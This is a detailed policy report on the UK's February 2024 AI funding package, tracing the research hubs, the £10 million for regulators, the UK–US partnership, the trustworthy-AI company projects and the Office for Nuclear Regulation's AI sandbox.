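# The UK's £100 million AI package of February 2024: regulators' funding, the UK–US research partnership and responsible-AI projects

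## What was in the February 2024 package, and how do its parts relate to the research hubs?

On 6 February 2024 the UK government announced more than £100 million for artificial intelligence (AI) and published its response to a public consultation on AI regulation. Most of the package went to nine university-led research hubs. The rest was for regulators, joint research with the United States, arts and humanities research on responsible AI, and projects meant to get trustworthy AI into use.

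The consultation concerned *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), a white paper, or statement of intended policy, from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The paper set out five principles. AI should be safe, secure and robust; its workings should be as open and explainable as the situation requires; it should treat people fairly; somebody should oversee it and answer for it; and people should be able to challenge a harm it causes and get a remedy. Ministers proposed no new AI regulator and, at first, no new law. Existing regulators would interpret the principles in their own fields. For example, the data protection authority would work out what fairness requires of a system that handles personal data, and the medicines regulator would deal with software that acts as a medical device.

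A scheme like that depends on the regulators who run it. DSIT received 409 written responses to its consultation. Most of those who answered the relevant question favoured a legal duty on regulators to have regard to the principles, but nearly a quarter added that regulators would need more resources to carry it out. In its formal reply, the UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), DSIT put off the legal duty, conceded that some regulators were "less prepared" than others, and offered money.

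A grant can buy a regulator skills and tools but not new legal powers, which some critics thought the regulators needed. Lord Tim Clement-Jones, who spoke for the Liberal Democrats on the digital economy, called £100 million "a drop in the ocean" in PoliticsHome's *UK Could End Up "Powerless" To Prevent AI Risks*, and said that the regulators had "no teeth". Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, argued that only binding rules would give companies a reason to comply and regulators the power to act. Greg Clark, the Conservative MP who chaired the Commons science committee, was more willing to wait, but favoured speeding up new rules if companies ignored the regulators or a gap in their powers appeared. He also credited ministers with taking up the committee's advice on regulators' capabilities.

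### The six awards

Five of the six awards came through UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public body that includes the research councils and Innovate UK, the business innovation agency. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) funds the hubs and runs the US partnership. The Arts and Humanities Research Council (AHRC) funds Bridging Responsible AI Divides (BRAID), a programme that brings arts and humanities research into responsible AI. Innovate UK's BridgeAI programme, which helps companies adopt AI, handles the company projects. These details come from the government's response and UKRI's same-day announcement, *£100m boost in AI research will propel transformative innovations*.

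| Strand | Amount | Funder | Source fund | Recipients | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research hubs | £80m | EPSRC | EPSRC funding; three hubs must credit UKRI's Strategic Priorities Fund | Nine hubs under eight lead universities | New AI methods, and AI for science, engineering and real-world data |
| Regulators' AI capability | £10m | DSIT | None named in the press release or the minister's statement | UK regulators | Research and practical tools for dealing with AI risks and opportunities |
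| US partnership | £9m | EPSRC | International Science Partnerships Fund | Researchers and innovators in UK–US partnerships | Safer, responsible and trustworthy AI; AI for scientific uses |
| BRAID scoping projects | £2m | AHRC | AHRC funding | Ten six-month projects | Defining responsible AI in sectors such as education, policing and the creative industries |
| BRAID second phase | £7.6m | AHRC | AHRC funding | Large demonstrator projects, fellowships and skills training | Extending the programme to 2027/28 |
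| Company projects | £19m | UKRI, through Innovate UK BridgeAI | Technology Missions Fund | 21 projects | Faster adoption of trusted and responsible AI and machine learning |

The response also mentions an "AI and Digital Hub", a pilot service in which four regulators would advise companies on the rules that apply to new products. It is not one of the nine research hubs.

Three of the nine research hubs work on the mathematics underneath AI. Michael Bronstein's Erlangen hub at Oxford uses geometry, topology and probability, Paul Fearnhead's ProbAI hub at Lancaster builds measures of uncertainty into AI methods, and Sidharth Jaggi's INFORMED-AI hub at Bristol applies information theory to distributed systems. The other six deal with science, engineering and real-world data. AIchemy, which Andrew Cooper and Kim Jelfs direct from Liverpool and Imperial College London, combines AI with robotics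 to discover chemicals. Themis Prodromakis's APRIL hub at Edinburgh makes tools for designing electronic materials and microchips, and Sotirios Tsaftaris's CHAI hub, also at Edinburgh, looks for cause and effect in health data. Seth Bullock's AI4CI hub at Bristol works with real-time data on, for example, pandemics and cities. David Barber's hub at University College London develops generative models, and Rajiv Ranjan's at Newcastle works to prevent cyber attacks on "edge" AI, which runs near the source of the data rather than on a central server. The hubs are networks more than single sites. *EPSRC AI hubs*, the Erlangen AI Hub's directory of all nine, lists eleven partner universities for the Newcastle hub.

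### What "over £100 million" adds up to

The government gave its total only as "over £100 million", and different official documents listed different things under much the same figure.

The three most publicised awards, £80 million for the hubs, £9 million for the US partnership and £10 million for the regulators, total £99 million. BRAID's £2 million brings the sum to £101 million. Donelan (2024), the Secretary of State, listed exactly these four awards in a written statement to Parliament, so "over £100 million" probably meant £101 million originally, though Donelan did not give the sum. DSIT's press release, *UK signals step change for regulators to strengthen AI leadership*, also included the £19 million for company projects, which makes £120 million. UKRI used "£100m" for a different selection, which left out the regulators and the companies but included BRAID's £7.6 million second phase,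 for a total of £98.6 million. The full response includes all six awards, which total £127.6 million.

The government and UKRI stated the six separate amounts and the totals of "over £100 million" and "£100m". They also gave a combined figure of "nearly £90 million" for the hubs and the US partnership, which add up to £89 million. The other totals are inferred by adding up the listed amounts. None of these totals includes the government's separate £100 million for the AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced models.

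The hubs account for 79% of the package if the total is £101 million, but only 63% if it is £127.6 million. Regulators received about a tenth of the smaller total and 8% of the larger, a small share given that DSIT put them in the headline of its press release. The money also covers different periods. The hub grants run for five years, so £80 million is about £16 million a year across nine hubs, whereas the first ten BRAID projects had six months.

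### How much of it was new

PoliticsHome reported that the £100 million was "existing funding", and UKRI's records support this for the hubs. EPSRC chose the hubs through two competitions. UKRI's *Artificial intelligence hubs for real data and for scientific and engineering research* offered up to £60 million for as many as six hubs, and its *Mathematical and computational foundations of artificial intelligence* offered up to £20 million for three more. Together, these account for the full £80 million. Full bids were due on 8 June 2023, and the terms required work to start by 1 February 2024, five days before ministers announced the hubs. UKRI (2023) had already listed AIchemy and APRIL among the successful outline bids in May 2023.

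PoliticsHome also understood that there was no timeline yet for establishing the hubs, which was wrong for at least one of them. Imperial College London's *CHAI* gives the health hub's dates as 1 February 2024 to 31 January 2029. The competitions were very likely under way before the white paper came out, because EPSRC had finished the first round of judging by May 2023, at most two months later. That is reason to doubt the minister for AI, Viscount Camrose, who said in UKRI's announcement that the investment was "only possible as a result of our pro-innovation approach".

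The £19 million for companies came from the Technology Missions Fund, to which the government had already committed £250 million. The £9 million for the US partnership came from the International Science Partnerships Fund, which also existed before the announcement. Including the hubs, £108 million of the £127.6 million came from competitions or funds older than the package. The February announcement still mattered for the US partnership and the company projects, because it said what their money was for. BRAID was already running, and AHRC "confirmed" the £7.6 million for its second phase, which could mean either new money or money already in the plans. The government called the regulators' £10 million a new programme but did not say which budget would pay for it. PoliticsHome's description covers this sum too, but the article gives no separate evidence for it.

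### Who was supposed to do what

EPSRC wanted the hubs to develop new AI. It refused to consider proposals in the mathematics competition that merely applied current methods to some area of use. In the other competition it did want applications, but bidders had to develop new AI together with the people who had the problem. The smaller strands mostly deal with what happens once a system exists. For example, the CHAI hub works on the methods behind software that predicts how a patient will respond to a treatment, while the £10 million was for the regulator that has to judge such software and the £19 million was for projects that bring trustworthy products into use. BRAID's researchers ask what responsible use would mean in a particular setting, such as a school or a police force. The US partnership was to develop methods for responsible AI that might also inform international rules.

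The hubs' work overlaps with other parts of the package. The US partnership covers AI for scientific uses, as does the AIchemy hub, and University College London's hub aims to develop "responsible" generative models. EPSRC told every hub to build responsible innovation into its work, to involve policymakers and government bodies, and to have policy officials on an independent advisory board. The six applied hubs could also ask for up to £1 million in flexible funds, which they could spend on work with policy officials, among other things. A hub that wanted to help a regulator was therefore allowed to, and could possibly get money for it.

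EPSRC did not require the hubs to help regulators understand AI. In both competitions, it mentioned regulators only when telling hubs to contact the relevant bodies if concerns arose under the National Security and Investment Act, which lets ministers screen business deals for security risks.

### UKRI's commitment on regulators

The one formal link between UKRI's research and the regulators is a promise in the response. The UK government announced there that UKRI would "improve links between regulators and the skills, expertise, and activities" that its AI investments support. It gave four examples:

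- Responsible AI UK, a £30.7 million national consortium under the University of Southampton
- the Trustworthy Autonomous Systems hub, the centre of a £33.7 million programme on whether people can rely on machines that act by themselves
- the UKRI AI Centres for Doctoral Training, which train PhD students
- the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI

The list does not include the nine new hubs, although the government announced their £80 million in the next paragraph. The examples follow the words "such as", so the promise does not exclude the hubs. They may be missing because they were five days old and had little expertise to offer.

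The summary of the response and Donelan's statement worded the promise differently, saying that "future investments in AI research" would support regulators' skills. The hubs were too new for the list of examples, but EPSRC had fixed their terms in 2023, so on a strict reading they were not future investments either.

Neither version of the commitment had a budget, a deadline or a way to measure success. The government also left it out of its list of next steps for 2024, which included the £10 million programme and the US partnership. An outsider would therefore have trouble telling whether the government had kept the commitment informally or forgotten it.

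I have found no public account of UKRI carrying it out between 2024 and 2026. UKRI's *Artificial intelligence and robotics theme*, an overview last updated on 12 November 2026, lists the hubs and all four of the named examples as separate investments and does not mention links to regulators. That is unsurprising in a general web page, and UKRI may well have arranged secondments or briefings without advertising them.

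Of the hubs, CHAI comes closest to having a working link with regulators. According to the University of Edinburgh's *CHAI AI Hub*, its consortium includes "regulatory entities", but the university does not name them or describe their role. CHAI also supported a workshop where researchers and practitioners discussed topics including the regulation of AI in healthcare. Neither fact is good evidence that UKRI's promise had any effect, because a health project has its own reasons to talk to regulators, who may have to approve what it makes.

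Two other connections were planned or expected. The University of Southampton's project plan for Responsible AI UK listed "UKRI AI Research Hubs" in the network that the consortium meant to build. EPSRC expected every hub to have or develop links with the Alan Turing Institute, but did not require it. The Turing is also one of the four bodies in UKRI's commitment and led one of the ten BRAID scoping projects, so it is the obvious go-between for hubs, regulators and BRAID. No record has been found of it acting as one, or of any joint project between a hub and either BRAID or the US partnership.

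## What became of the £10 million for regulators?

The government planned to open a £10 million fund for regulators in the summer of 2024, but no public evidence has been found that it did. In 2025 a new office within DSIT gave regulators up to £3.6 million for AI projects. No document has been found that links this money to the £10 million.

### The plan in 2024

When it announced the £10 million, the UK government said the money would "prepare and upskill" regulators through research and practical tools. Ministers also asked key regulators to publish their plans for AI, including an account of their skills, by 30 April 2024. Fourteen regulators received the request, according to the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024). DSIT published *Regulators' strategic approaches to AI* on 1 May.

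This order was sensible because ministers could find out what the regulators lacked before sharing out the money. Sharing it out took longer. Asked in a parliamentary question how much of the £10 million it had allocated, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology gave no figure and wrote that it was still designing the mechanism. It expected to launch the fund "this summer" and to allocate the money during that financial year and 2025/26. The reply very likely dates from April or May 2024, when the 2024/25 financial year had begun and Donelan was still Secretary of State.

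Labour won the general election in July 2024, so ministers who had not designed the fund became responsible for launching it. No call for bids from that summer has been found, nor any award from the £10 million in 2024/25. DSIT may have given regulators money without publicity, but that would be odd for a programme the previous government had advertised prominently.

### Was £10 million enough?

In its report of 28 May 2024, the Commons committee called the £10 million "clearly insufficient". Its main worry was regulators' capacity, since they would have to monitor AI in their sectors on top of their existing work, and some would have to run expensive investigations.

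The committee's chief example was Ofcom, the communications regulator, which was already taking on a large set of new online safety powers. Its chief executive, Dame Melanie Dawes, told the MPs that the Treasury had held Ofcom to a flat cash budget for many years, and that more work on AI would need "new resources". Ofcom is funded by fees from the companies it regulates, so part of its difficulty was that it needed permission to spend more, and a one-off grant would not remove the Treasury's cap.

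The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee also calculated that an equal split of the £10 million among the fourteen regulators would give each about £714,000, equivalent to 0.0085% of Microsoft's annual UK turnover. The comparison is not very informative, because Microsoft's turnover includes everything it sells in the country, and a regulator need not be as rich as the companies it supervises. The cost of the work is a better measure. In 2025 the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) received £261,028 for a seven-month project on two uses of AI. An equal share of the £10 million would have paid for more than two projects of that size at each regulator. This would have been a reasonable start, but it would not have supported a permanent team for long, so the committee's overall judgement was probably right.

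In their defence, ministers said they had never meant the £10 million to cover the full cost. They described it as money to "jumpstart" regulators' capabilities, and Donelan and DSIT's most senior official, Sarah Munby, told the committee that the government would keep supporting regulators as required. Ofcom, the Competition and Markets Authority, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Information Commissioner's Office all told the MPs that they were well placed to respond to AI. Other regulators had told the Committee on Standards in Public Life, which advises the government on ethics, that tight budgets limited how fast and how widely they could act.

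The MPs wanted the next government to agree further funding with the regulators and to consider a one-off or recurring levy on industry. The new government published its reply in January 2025. According to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025), ministers promised to help regulators keep developing guidance for their own sectors, including through a new body, the Regulatory Innovation Office.

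### The AI Capability Fund

The Labour government set up the Regulatory Innovation Office (RIO) inside DSIT in October 2024. Its job is to find regulations and procedures that hold back new technology and get them changed. Its chair, Lord Willetts, wrote that regulators should be "tech positive". In its first-year report, the Regulatory Innovation Office (2025) listed four priorities: space, engineering biology, drones and other autonomous technology, and AI in healthcare.

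RIO's AI Capability Fund was taking bids by June 2025. On 3 September the government announced the first results in *Investment in British AI companies hits record levels*, which put the money for regulators at £2.7 million. By 21 October RIO gave the total as up to £3.6 million. Neither document explains the increase. The £800,000 awarded to the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), through which four regulators work together, would account for most of it if it came on top of the £2.7 million. That is a guess, and the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced the forum's award on the same evening as the £2.7 million, so that figure may already include it.

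| Recipient | Known sum | Project |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum | £800,000 | A prototype digital library where businesses can find digital rules and policy in one place |
| Office for Nuclear Regulation | £261,028 | A regulatory sandbox on AI in nuclear installations |
| Civil Aviation Authority | Not found | AI to analyse air accident reports; AI assistants and simulators to help with drone approvals |
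| Ofgem, the energy regulator | Not found | An AI tool to speed up the release of as much as £30 billion for infrastructure projects |
| Information Commissioner's Office | Not found | Groundwork for real-world tests of AI data protection technologies |
| Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles | Not found | Research on rules for self-driving vehicles in places such as ports, airports and factories |

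The two known sums come from DRCF (2025) and ONR. They add up to £1.06 million, less than a third of the fund.

Two health regulators also received money from RIO. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency is testing AI tools to help its experts assess clinical trials and license medicines, and the Care Quality Commission is using voice technology in inspections. RIO presented these projects as the joint work of two funds, so it is hard to tell which fund paid for what. The other fund was the Regulators' Pioneer Fund, a separate and larger scheme that awarded about £8.9 million in October 2025.

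### Was it the same money?

There are some reasons to think so. DSIT was responsible for both funds, and both were meant to improve regulators' AI capability. The 2025 awards also fell in the second of the two financial years in which DSIT had planned to allocate the £10 million.

On the other hand, the Regulatory Innovation Office (RIO) called the AI Capability Fund "new" and described it without mentioning the £10 million. RIO also asked bidders to support the AI Opportunities Action Plan, which Labour adopted in January 2025. In its final report on the nuclear project, ONR discussed the Conservatives' white paper only as background to its own approach to AI and credited the money to RIO's fund alone. This evidence is suggestive at best, because a new government might well describe a fund as new even if it had inherited the budget.

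At least £6.4 million of the £10 million has no known use, and the same is true of the whole sum if none of the AI Capability Fund came from it. Most likely, Labour let the original scheme lapse and RIO later took up part of its purpose with a smaller budget. DSIT could settle this by publishing a breakdown of its spending or answering a direct question in Parliament, but no such breakdown or answer has turned up.

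### What ONR did with its award

The nuclear project is by far the best documented. It was a regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting in which a regulator and firms test a new technology or rule before wider use. The participants examined companies' designs in workshops, without running an AI system in a nuclear plant, and asked what would be needed to show that the designs were safe.

ONR explained the reason for the project in its bid, *Accelerating deployment of artificial intelligence in nuclear installations* (2025). Nuclear companies had told it that they were reluctant to adopt new technology partly because they could not predict how regulators would respond, which meant that even a safe new design might delay a project. ONR wanted to reduce that uncertainty and to see the industry move gradually from uses in which AI has little autonomy and a failure would matter little to more ambitious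 ones.

The grant was to pay for ONR's staff, a contractor with AI expertise and other regulators' time, while the companies covered their own expenses. ONR (2026) withheld a breakdown of the costs when it answered a freedom of information request, saying that competitors could exploit the information. It said it had invited interest on LinkedIn and at an industry forum, and had appointed the contractor through its usual competitive process.

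According to ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026), the workshop participants met three times for each of the two test cases, first online for two hours, then for half a day, and finally in person for a full day. They drafted parts of a mock assurance case, a structured argument that a system is fit for its job. It rested on three claims: that the developers had defined the system's requirements well enough, that the system met them at the start, and that it would continue to meet them. They then asked what evidence each claim would need and whether anyone was likely to have it.

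The first test case was weld inspection. A bad weld can leak radioactive material, so radiographers examine images of welds for pores and other flaws. Rolls-Royce Submarines and the company building the Hinkley Point C power station were interested in having AI do the first inspection. One component would separate images without defects from those with defects, and another would decide which defects needed action. A radiographer would check all the images with actionable defects but only a sample of those the AI had cleared. The target was the current industry standard, a 90% probability of detecting an actionable defect, at a 95% confidence level.

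This arrangement is weakest when the AI misses a defect, because a person may never look at that image. Developers can make the system more cautious, but it will then raise more false alarms and create more work. They also have few examples of defects to train it on, since nuclear manufacturers make few bad welds. ONR suggested that developers consider early whether they could use artificial data or data from elsewhere.

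The second test case, on nuclear waste, came from Sellafield and Nuclear Restoration Services, which both manage old nuclear sites. It covered two systems. One would film drops of radioactive sludge, estimate from their shape how runny the sludge was, and advise an operator how far to fill a storage container. Its developers hoped to characterise at least two in three drops correctly, but had not yet assembled the training data. The other would pick out particular items of waste for sorting, and a separate detector would then check their radioactivity. Workers who currently do this by hand send nothing to the wrong category. The AI's detection performance was about 80%, so its advantage was speed, and the companies would have to improve it or rely heavily on the other checks.

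The possible savings are large compared with the grant. ONR reported estimates of about £20 million for weld inspection on a typical new power station, £100 million to £500 million for the sludge system, and more than £400 million for sorting if the industry used it widely. The last two figures come from Sellafield and the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority, both of which have an interest in the technology, and the workshops did not test them.

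ONR's main conclusion was that it had found "no fundamental reasons" why the proposed systems would be incompatible with existing regulation. This is a modest result. UK nuclear law mostly sets goals and leaves companies to show how they will meet them, so it would have been surprising if it had ruled out AI entirely. ONR added that whether the systems were safe enough would depend on their detailed design, and that an independent team would judge any real application. In some of the proposed uses, the AI had only a minor role and other steps would partly make up for its mistakes. These were easier cases than the ones ONR eventually hopes to reach, although the participants discussed more ambitious versions.

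The practical findings are more useful. A company that buys an AI system remains legally responsible for it, yet the nuclear industry has few people who can assess one. Suppliers may be unwilling to share the evidence needed for a safety case because it would reveal their intellectual property. A system that works at one site needs a new assessment before another site uses it. When a system or its data changes, the company has to work out how much to retest.

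ONR also summarised separate research it had commissioned, which came out in April 2026 and was less encouraging. The researchers concluded that nobody had yet found a suitable way to assure AI whose failure would have serious consequences. But they thought companies could use AI in many nuclear applications if they combined it with other technology.

The project's effect on regulators' capability, which the fund was meant to improve, is harder to judge. The regulators who took part gave positive feedback about what they had learned, but ONR published no test of their knowledge before and after. ONR had also proposed to explore a framework for judging how ready an AI system was for regulatory assessment, so that companies could plan with more confidence. This work seems not to have been carried out. The final report contains no such framework, and ONR listed work on "wider frameworks" among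 its tasks for the rest of 2026.

Part of the problem was that ONR had only seven months from the announcement to the deadline of 31 March 2026. It acknowledged that it had left out other relevant examples and given suppliers and outside experts less chance to take part. It concluded that sandboxes need dedicated funding, and that government competitions may not provide the money when the industry needs it. One option it is considering is for the industry to pay, based on priorities that companies agree among themselves. This resembles the levy that the Commons committee had suggested two years earlier, except that it would be voluntary.

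### From AI risks to faster approvals

The 2024 announcement gave equal place to AI's risks and its opportunities, but in September 2025 the government presented the £2.7 million as part of a push to "slash regulatory burdens" and said it would help bring new technologies to market faster. Kyle said in ONR's announcement of its award, "This isn't about cutting safety corners".

The new emphasis affected what regulators could do with the money. A regulator can use AI in its own work or learn to regulate other people's AI. These take different skills, though they overlap a little, since staff who use AI every day will presumably learn something about how it goes wrong. Ofgem's tool, an example of the first, may well get infrastructure built sooner, but it will not do much to help Ofgem decide whether an energy company's AI is safe. The nuclear sandbox and the research on self-driving vehicles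 are examples of the second.

RIO's objectives for bidders included developing the regulation of AI in the UK and using AI to improve the results of regulation, for public safety or economic growth. The original purpose therefore survived, but it shared a smaller fund with projects to make regulators more productive. The split between the two is unknown because most of the individual sums are unknown. The £10 million might also have funded both kinds of project, since ministers had always meant it to cover opportunities as well as risks, and no detailed terms for it have been found.

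Ministers also changed what they asked of regulators. In 2024 they wanted regulators to publish plans for dealing with AI. The 2025 action plan, as quoted in ONR's bid, called on regulators to "scale up their AI capabilities" and to accelerate AI in priority sectors, including through sandboxes. No later request for a full set of published plans has turned up. In a written answer given after the action plan, recorded in UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, the government said that departments were working with regulators to "support them on their AI capability needs". This could mean that each regulator should now look to its own department for help rather than to a central fund.

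ONR and RIO are due to review the nuclear project together in early 2027 and check whether the companies have taken their systems any further. RIO's position may have changed by then. The UK got a new prime minister in July 2026, and there have been reports of the abolition of DSIT, the department RIO belongs to. No announcement has turned up about what either means for RIO or for another round of the AI Capability Fund.

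## What did the UK–US partnership and the company projects pay for?

The £19 million for companies went to 21 named projects. About a third aimed to check or monitor AI systems, and most of the others seem to have been AI products for particular industries. There is no known award from the £9 million for research with the United States, and EPSRC had probably spent none of that money by the end of 2024.

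### The fund behind the US partnership

The International Science Partnerships Fund pays for British researchers to work with colleagues abroad. According to DSIT's *International Science Partnerships Fund (ISPF)*, the fund started in December 2022 with £119 million, and the government later added £218 million for research with low- and middle-income countries. The added money counts as overseas aid, so a partnership with the US had to draw on the original £119 million or on any money the fund received after its first budget ended in March 2025.

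DSIT sets the fund's themes and priority countries. The fund's 22 partner organisations, including UKRI, the Met Office and the British Academy, each design their own programmes and choose which projects to fund. UKRI splits its share among the research councils, including EPSRC.

UKRI announced that the partnership would cover responsible AI and AI for science, and expected the research to help British policymakers and regulators. The announcement did not name an American funder or university, or explain how EPSRC would choose the projects. The partnership was separate from the agreement between the two countries' AI safety institutes.

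### Where is the £9 million?

The best evidence is an evaluation framework by Technopolis, a consultancy that DSIT hired to plan an evaluation of the fund. The framework lists a "UK-USA AI Partnership Programme" among EPSRC's programmes. This is almost certainly the partnership that ministers announced, since the council, fund, country and subject all match.

The programme was to fund research grants, exchanges and collaborations between individual laboratories. Its topics included data ethics, algorithmic bias and explainability (being able to tell why a system gave a particular answer). Other disciplines are mentioned only as fields where researchers would combine AI with these principles, so AI for science seems to have become the less important of the two subjects. Technopolis also listed Canada as a partner country.

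The £9 million is harder to match to recorded funding. Technopolis recorded an allocation of £450,000, a twentieth of that sum, for the three financial years to March 2025. The full £9 million could hardly have been allocated in those years, because EPSRC had £10.8 million from the fund for all its work outside overseas aid, and two other programmes accounted for more than £8 million of that. No non-aid programme run by any of the 22 organisations had more than £6.25 million.

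EPSRC probably planned to spend most of the £9 million after March 2025. Ministers announced the money less than 14 months before that date, and research grants often run for several years. If so, the announcement relied on budgets the fund did not yet have. DSIT's later evaluation of the fund, *International Science Partnerships Fund (ISPF)* (2025), called uncertainty about future funding the most significant barrier to long-term partnerships.

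By March 2024, less than two months after the announcement, EPSRC had made no awards under the programme and spent nothing. It had apparently still spent nothing on the programme by that December. DSIT counted four EPSRC programmes with any spending by then, all under the theme "Resilient Planet". The AI partnership came only under "Transformative Technologies", so it was not one of the four unless EPSRC had relabelled it.

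Even a quick start after that would have left most of the first budget unspent by March 2025. The non-aid programmes in DSIT's reporting system that had not yet spent anything expected to spend £3.8 million in total by then. If the AI partnership had accounted for all of this, it would still have used less than half of its £9 million.

Other programmes were slow too, and DSIT warned that the fund might underspend. In a trial assessment of ten programmes, the evaluators gave the fund an average of 1.5 out of 4 for attracting money from foreign partners, partly because timetables did not match and organisations had too little time to build partnerships. No matching American money has been found for the AI programme. EPSRC had managed this kind of collaboration elsewhere, making four awards by March 2024 under a clean energy and climate programme led by the US National Science Foundation. The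 lack of an American funder to lead the AI partnership may therefore be part of the explanation, though no document confirms it.

No call for bids, project title, leader or result from the partnership has turned up either. UKRI's public grants database may hold awards that nobody publicised. UKRI's own guide to the fund, *Area of investment and support*, was last updated in February 2026. It gives two examples of successful work, on AI for bioscience and on adapting to climate change, and neither is EPSRC's partnership.

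### Other UK–US grants for AI

Other schemes also fit the description "AI for scientific uses", but they are probably separate from the £9 million, because UKRI said that EPSRC would deliver that money. The Biotechnology and Biological Sciences Research Council had £6.25 million from the same fund for AI in bioscience, with the US as one of seven partner countries, and had made 32 awards by March 2024. The Science and Technology Facilities Council has its own partnerships with the US, including one called "Artificial Intelligence for Realistic Science". It funds these directly, without open applications, because they involve very large facilities.

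Responsible AI UK (RAi UK), the national consortium, also paid for international partnerships. It offered up to £1 million in grants of £20,000 to £100,000, with three deadlines between September and November 2023 (RAi UK, 2023). Some winners had American partners, and RAi UK lists a University of Southampton project with Northeastern University on the responsible use of AI in mental health. The terms required projects to start by 1 February 2024, five days before ministers announced the package, so this money cannot be part of it.

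In early 2025, AHRC invited bids for humanities research with US-based researchers on the ethical, legal and social implications of AI, according to Oxford Faculty of Law's *AHRC BRAID DOT*. The topic is close to the first of the partnership's subjects, but a different council ran the competition and no link to the £9 million has emerged.

### How companies won the £19 million

The £19 million came from the Technology Missions Fund, which UKRI uses to support technologies that the government considers critical. The fund's senior owner is Kedar Pandya of EPSRC. The fund has also paid for academic work on responsible AI, including £4 million for projects that, according to UKRI's *£12 million for UK projects to address rapid AI advances*, look at responsible use in specific contexts.

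The competition, Accelerating Trustworthy AI, was well under way before the package. Innovate UK opened the first phase on 12 December 2022, before the white paper. Innovate UK's *Funding competition Accelerating trustworthy AI* set out a budget of up to £21 million, with £2 million for phase one and the rest for phase two, subject to approval by the business department and the Treasury. Assessors judged the phase two bids between 9 and 23 October 2023, according to UKRI's *Accelerating trustworthy AI* (2023), so what was mainly new in February 2024 was the list of winners.

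In phase one, companies could apply for £25,000 to £50,000 for a feasibility study lasting up to three months. The grant could cover all their eligible costs, and up to 40% of those costs could go towards building a consortium. They had to recruit at least two small or medium-sized businesses that would use the product, one large organisation and one research organisation. They also had to write a technical report on their plans for phase two.

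UKRI's *£54m to develop secure AI that can help solve major challenges* reported 42 feasibility studies, an average of nearly £48,000 each. Innovate UK planned to invite successful consortia to bid for phase two projects, which would last 12 months and cost between £700,000 and £1.2 million. Twenty-one won, so at most half of the phase one projects went further. If the whole £19 million went on grants, the average award was about £905,000. The winners could also get training and expert advice through BridgeAI.

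This was a sensible way to run the competition because Innovate UK could try out 42 ideas for about the price of two full projects. The consortium rule also required each developer to find some likely users before applying for substantial funding.

### Who won

UKRI's *£19 million to accelerate trustworthy and responsible AI* names all the projects and says they involved more than 116 businesses and research organisations. It does not give each project's funding or describe most of them, so the grouping below relies mainly on the project titles.

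| Apparent aim | Lead companies and subjects |
|---|---|
| Checking, monitoring or measuring AI | Aival (radiology products); RAIQC (medical imaging); Newton's Tree (a monitoring service); nquiringminds (a "bill of materials" for AI); Holistic AI (risk management for insurance); Wyser (bias in "ASR", presumably automatic speech recognition); Etiq AI (software for trustworthy AI) |
| Fixing a known fault | Algomo (false answers from customer service AI) |
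| AI products for an industry or task | Stratiphy (investment); Visualist (interior design); Glideology (construction); Robok (logistics); AI for Global Goals (training and personal development); Block Dox (building management); Eolas Insight (mapping); Advanced Infrastructure Technology (energy data); Direk (energy saving); The Data Analysis Bureau (risk estimation) |
| Unclear from the title | Habitat Learn (DeepMyna); Thema AI (Thema AI); All Street Research (ASIMOV) |

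The radiology project has one of the clearest links to safety. Aival planned software that would let clinical staff test commercial AI products independently at their own hospital. A product that works well in one hospital may do worse in another with different scanners or patients, and a buyer without such a tool has to rely heavily on the manufacturer's figures. Participants in the nuclear sandbox later had the same difficulty moving AI between sites. RAIQC's project covered medical imaging AI before it goes on sale and afterwards, when a change in patients or equipment could make it less accurate. Tools like these could be useful to the medicines regulator, but no evidence has been found that it took part in either project.

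Holistic AI's project aimed to build a risk management platform that insurers could use to create products. If insurers could measure the risks of an AI system well enough to charge more to cover a dangerous one, its owner would have a financial reason to make it safer. This approach depends on insurers having enough data about AI failures to set a sensible price.

The best documented winner is Stratiphy, a London company that sells personalised investment software. It received £1 million for Stratlib.AI, a "trusted" machine learning platform for asset and credit managers. BusinessCloud reported that the grant would improve the company's existing product. Stratiphy's partners included Smart Pension, which provides technology for workplace pensions; the wealth manager Aventur; and Chenavari, a specialist in structured credit (investments built from bundles of debt).

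The universities of Bristol and Birmingham joined them. John Cartlidge at Bristol contributed expertise in AI and financial modelling, and the university's *Funding award (£1m UKRI Innovate UK - Stratlib.AI)* (2024) says that the grant would pay for one postdoctoral researcher to work with him for 12 months. Karen Elliott at Birmingham, who specialises in trustworthy uses of AI, said in the university's *£1 million awarded for consortium to advance trustworthy AI solutions* that the finance industry must understand AI and use it responsibly.

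These accounts do not explain what would make the platform trustworthy, such as a particular danger it would reduce or a test it would have to pass. The consortium hoped to produce solutions "trusted by end-users", but investors have often trusted bad models. Elliott's involvement is some reason to think the consortium took the question more seriously than its publicity suggests.

### What "trustworthy" required of applicants

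Innovate UK told phase one applicants to show how they would contribute to "trusted and responsible" AI, and it ruled out projects that did not do so clearly. Its rules defined neither word. Applicants could not rely on the white paper's five principles, because DSIT published them two months after phase one closed.

The application form focused heavily on business. Only one of the ten scored questions asked directly about trusted and responsible AI, and this was one of eight points the answer had to cover. Another was how the project would make the company more competitive. In other answers, applicants had to include ethical and regulatory issues when describing risks, and social effects such as health and safety when describing wider impacts. Other questions asked about the size of the market, how the company would reach customers and make a profit, and how public money would speed up commercialisation.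 The phase two form may have asked for more on safety, but no copy of it has turned up.

Innovate UK openly gave the competition's aim as faster adoption of trusted and responsible AI, and a business agency can reasonably consider whether the results will sell. There is also a decent argument that safety and adoption support each other. If hospitals hold back because they cannot tell which products work, a tool for testing them should lead to more use of AI and fewer mistakes. The argument applies well to Aival but less well to Visualist's "explainable" assistant for interior designers, because unexplained design suggestions put few people at risk.

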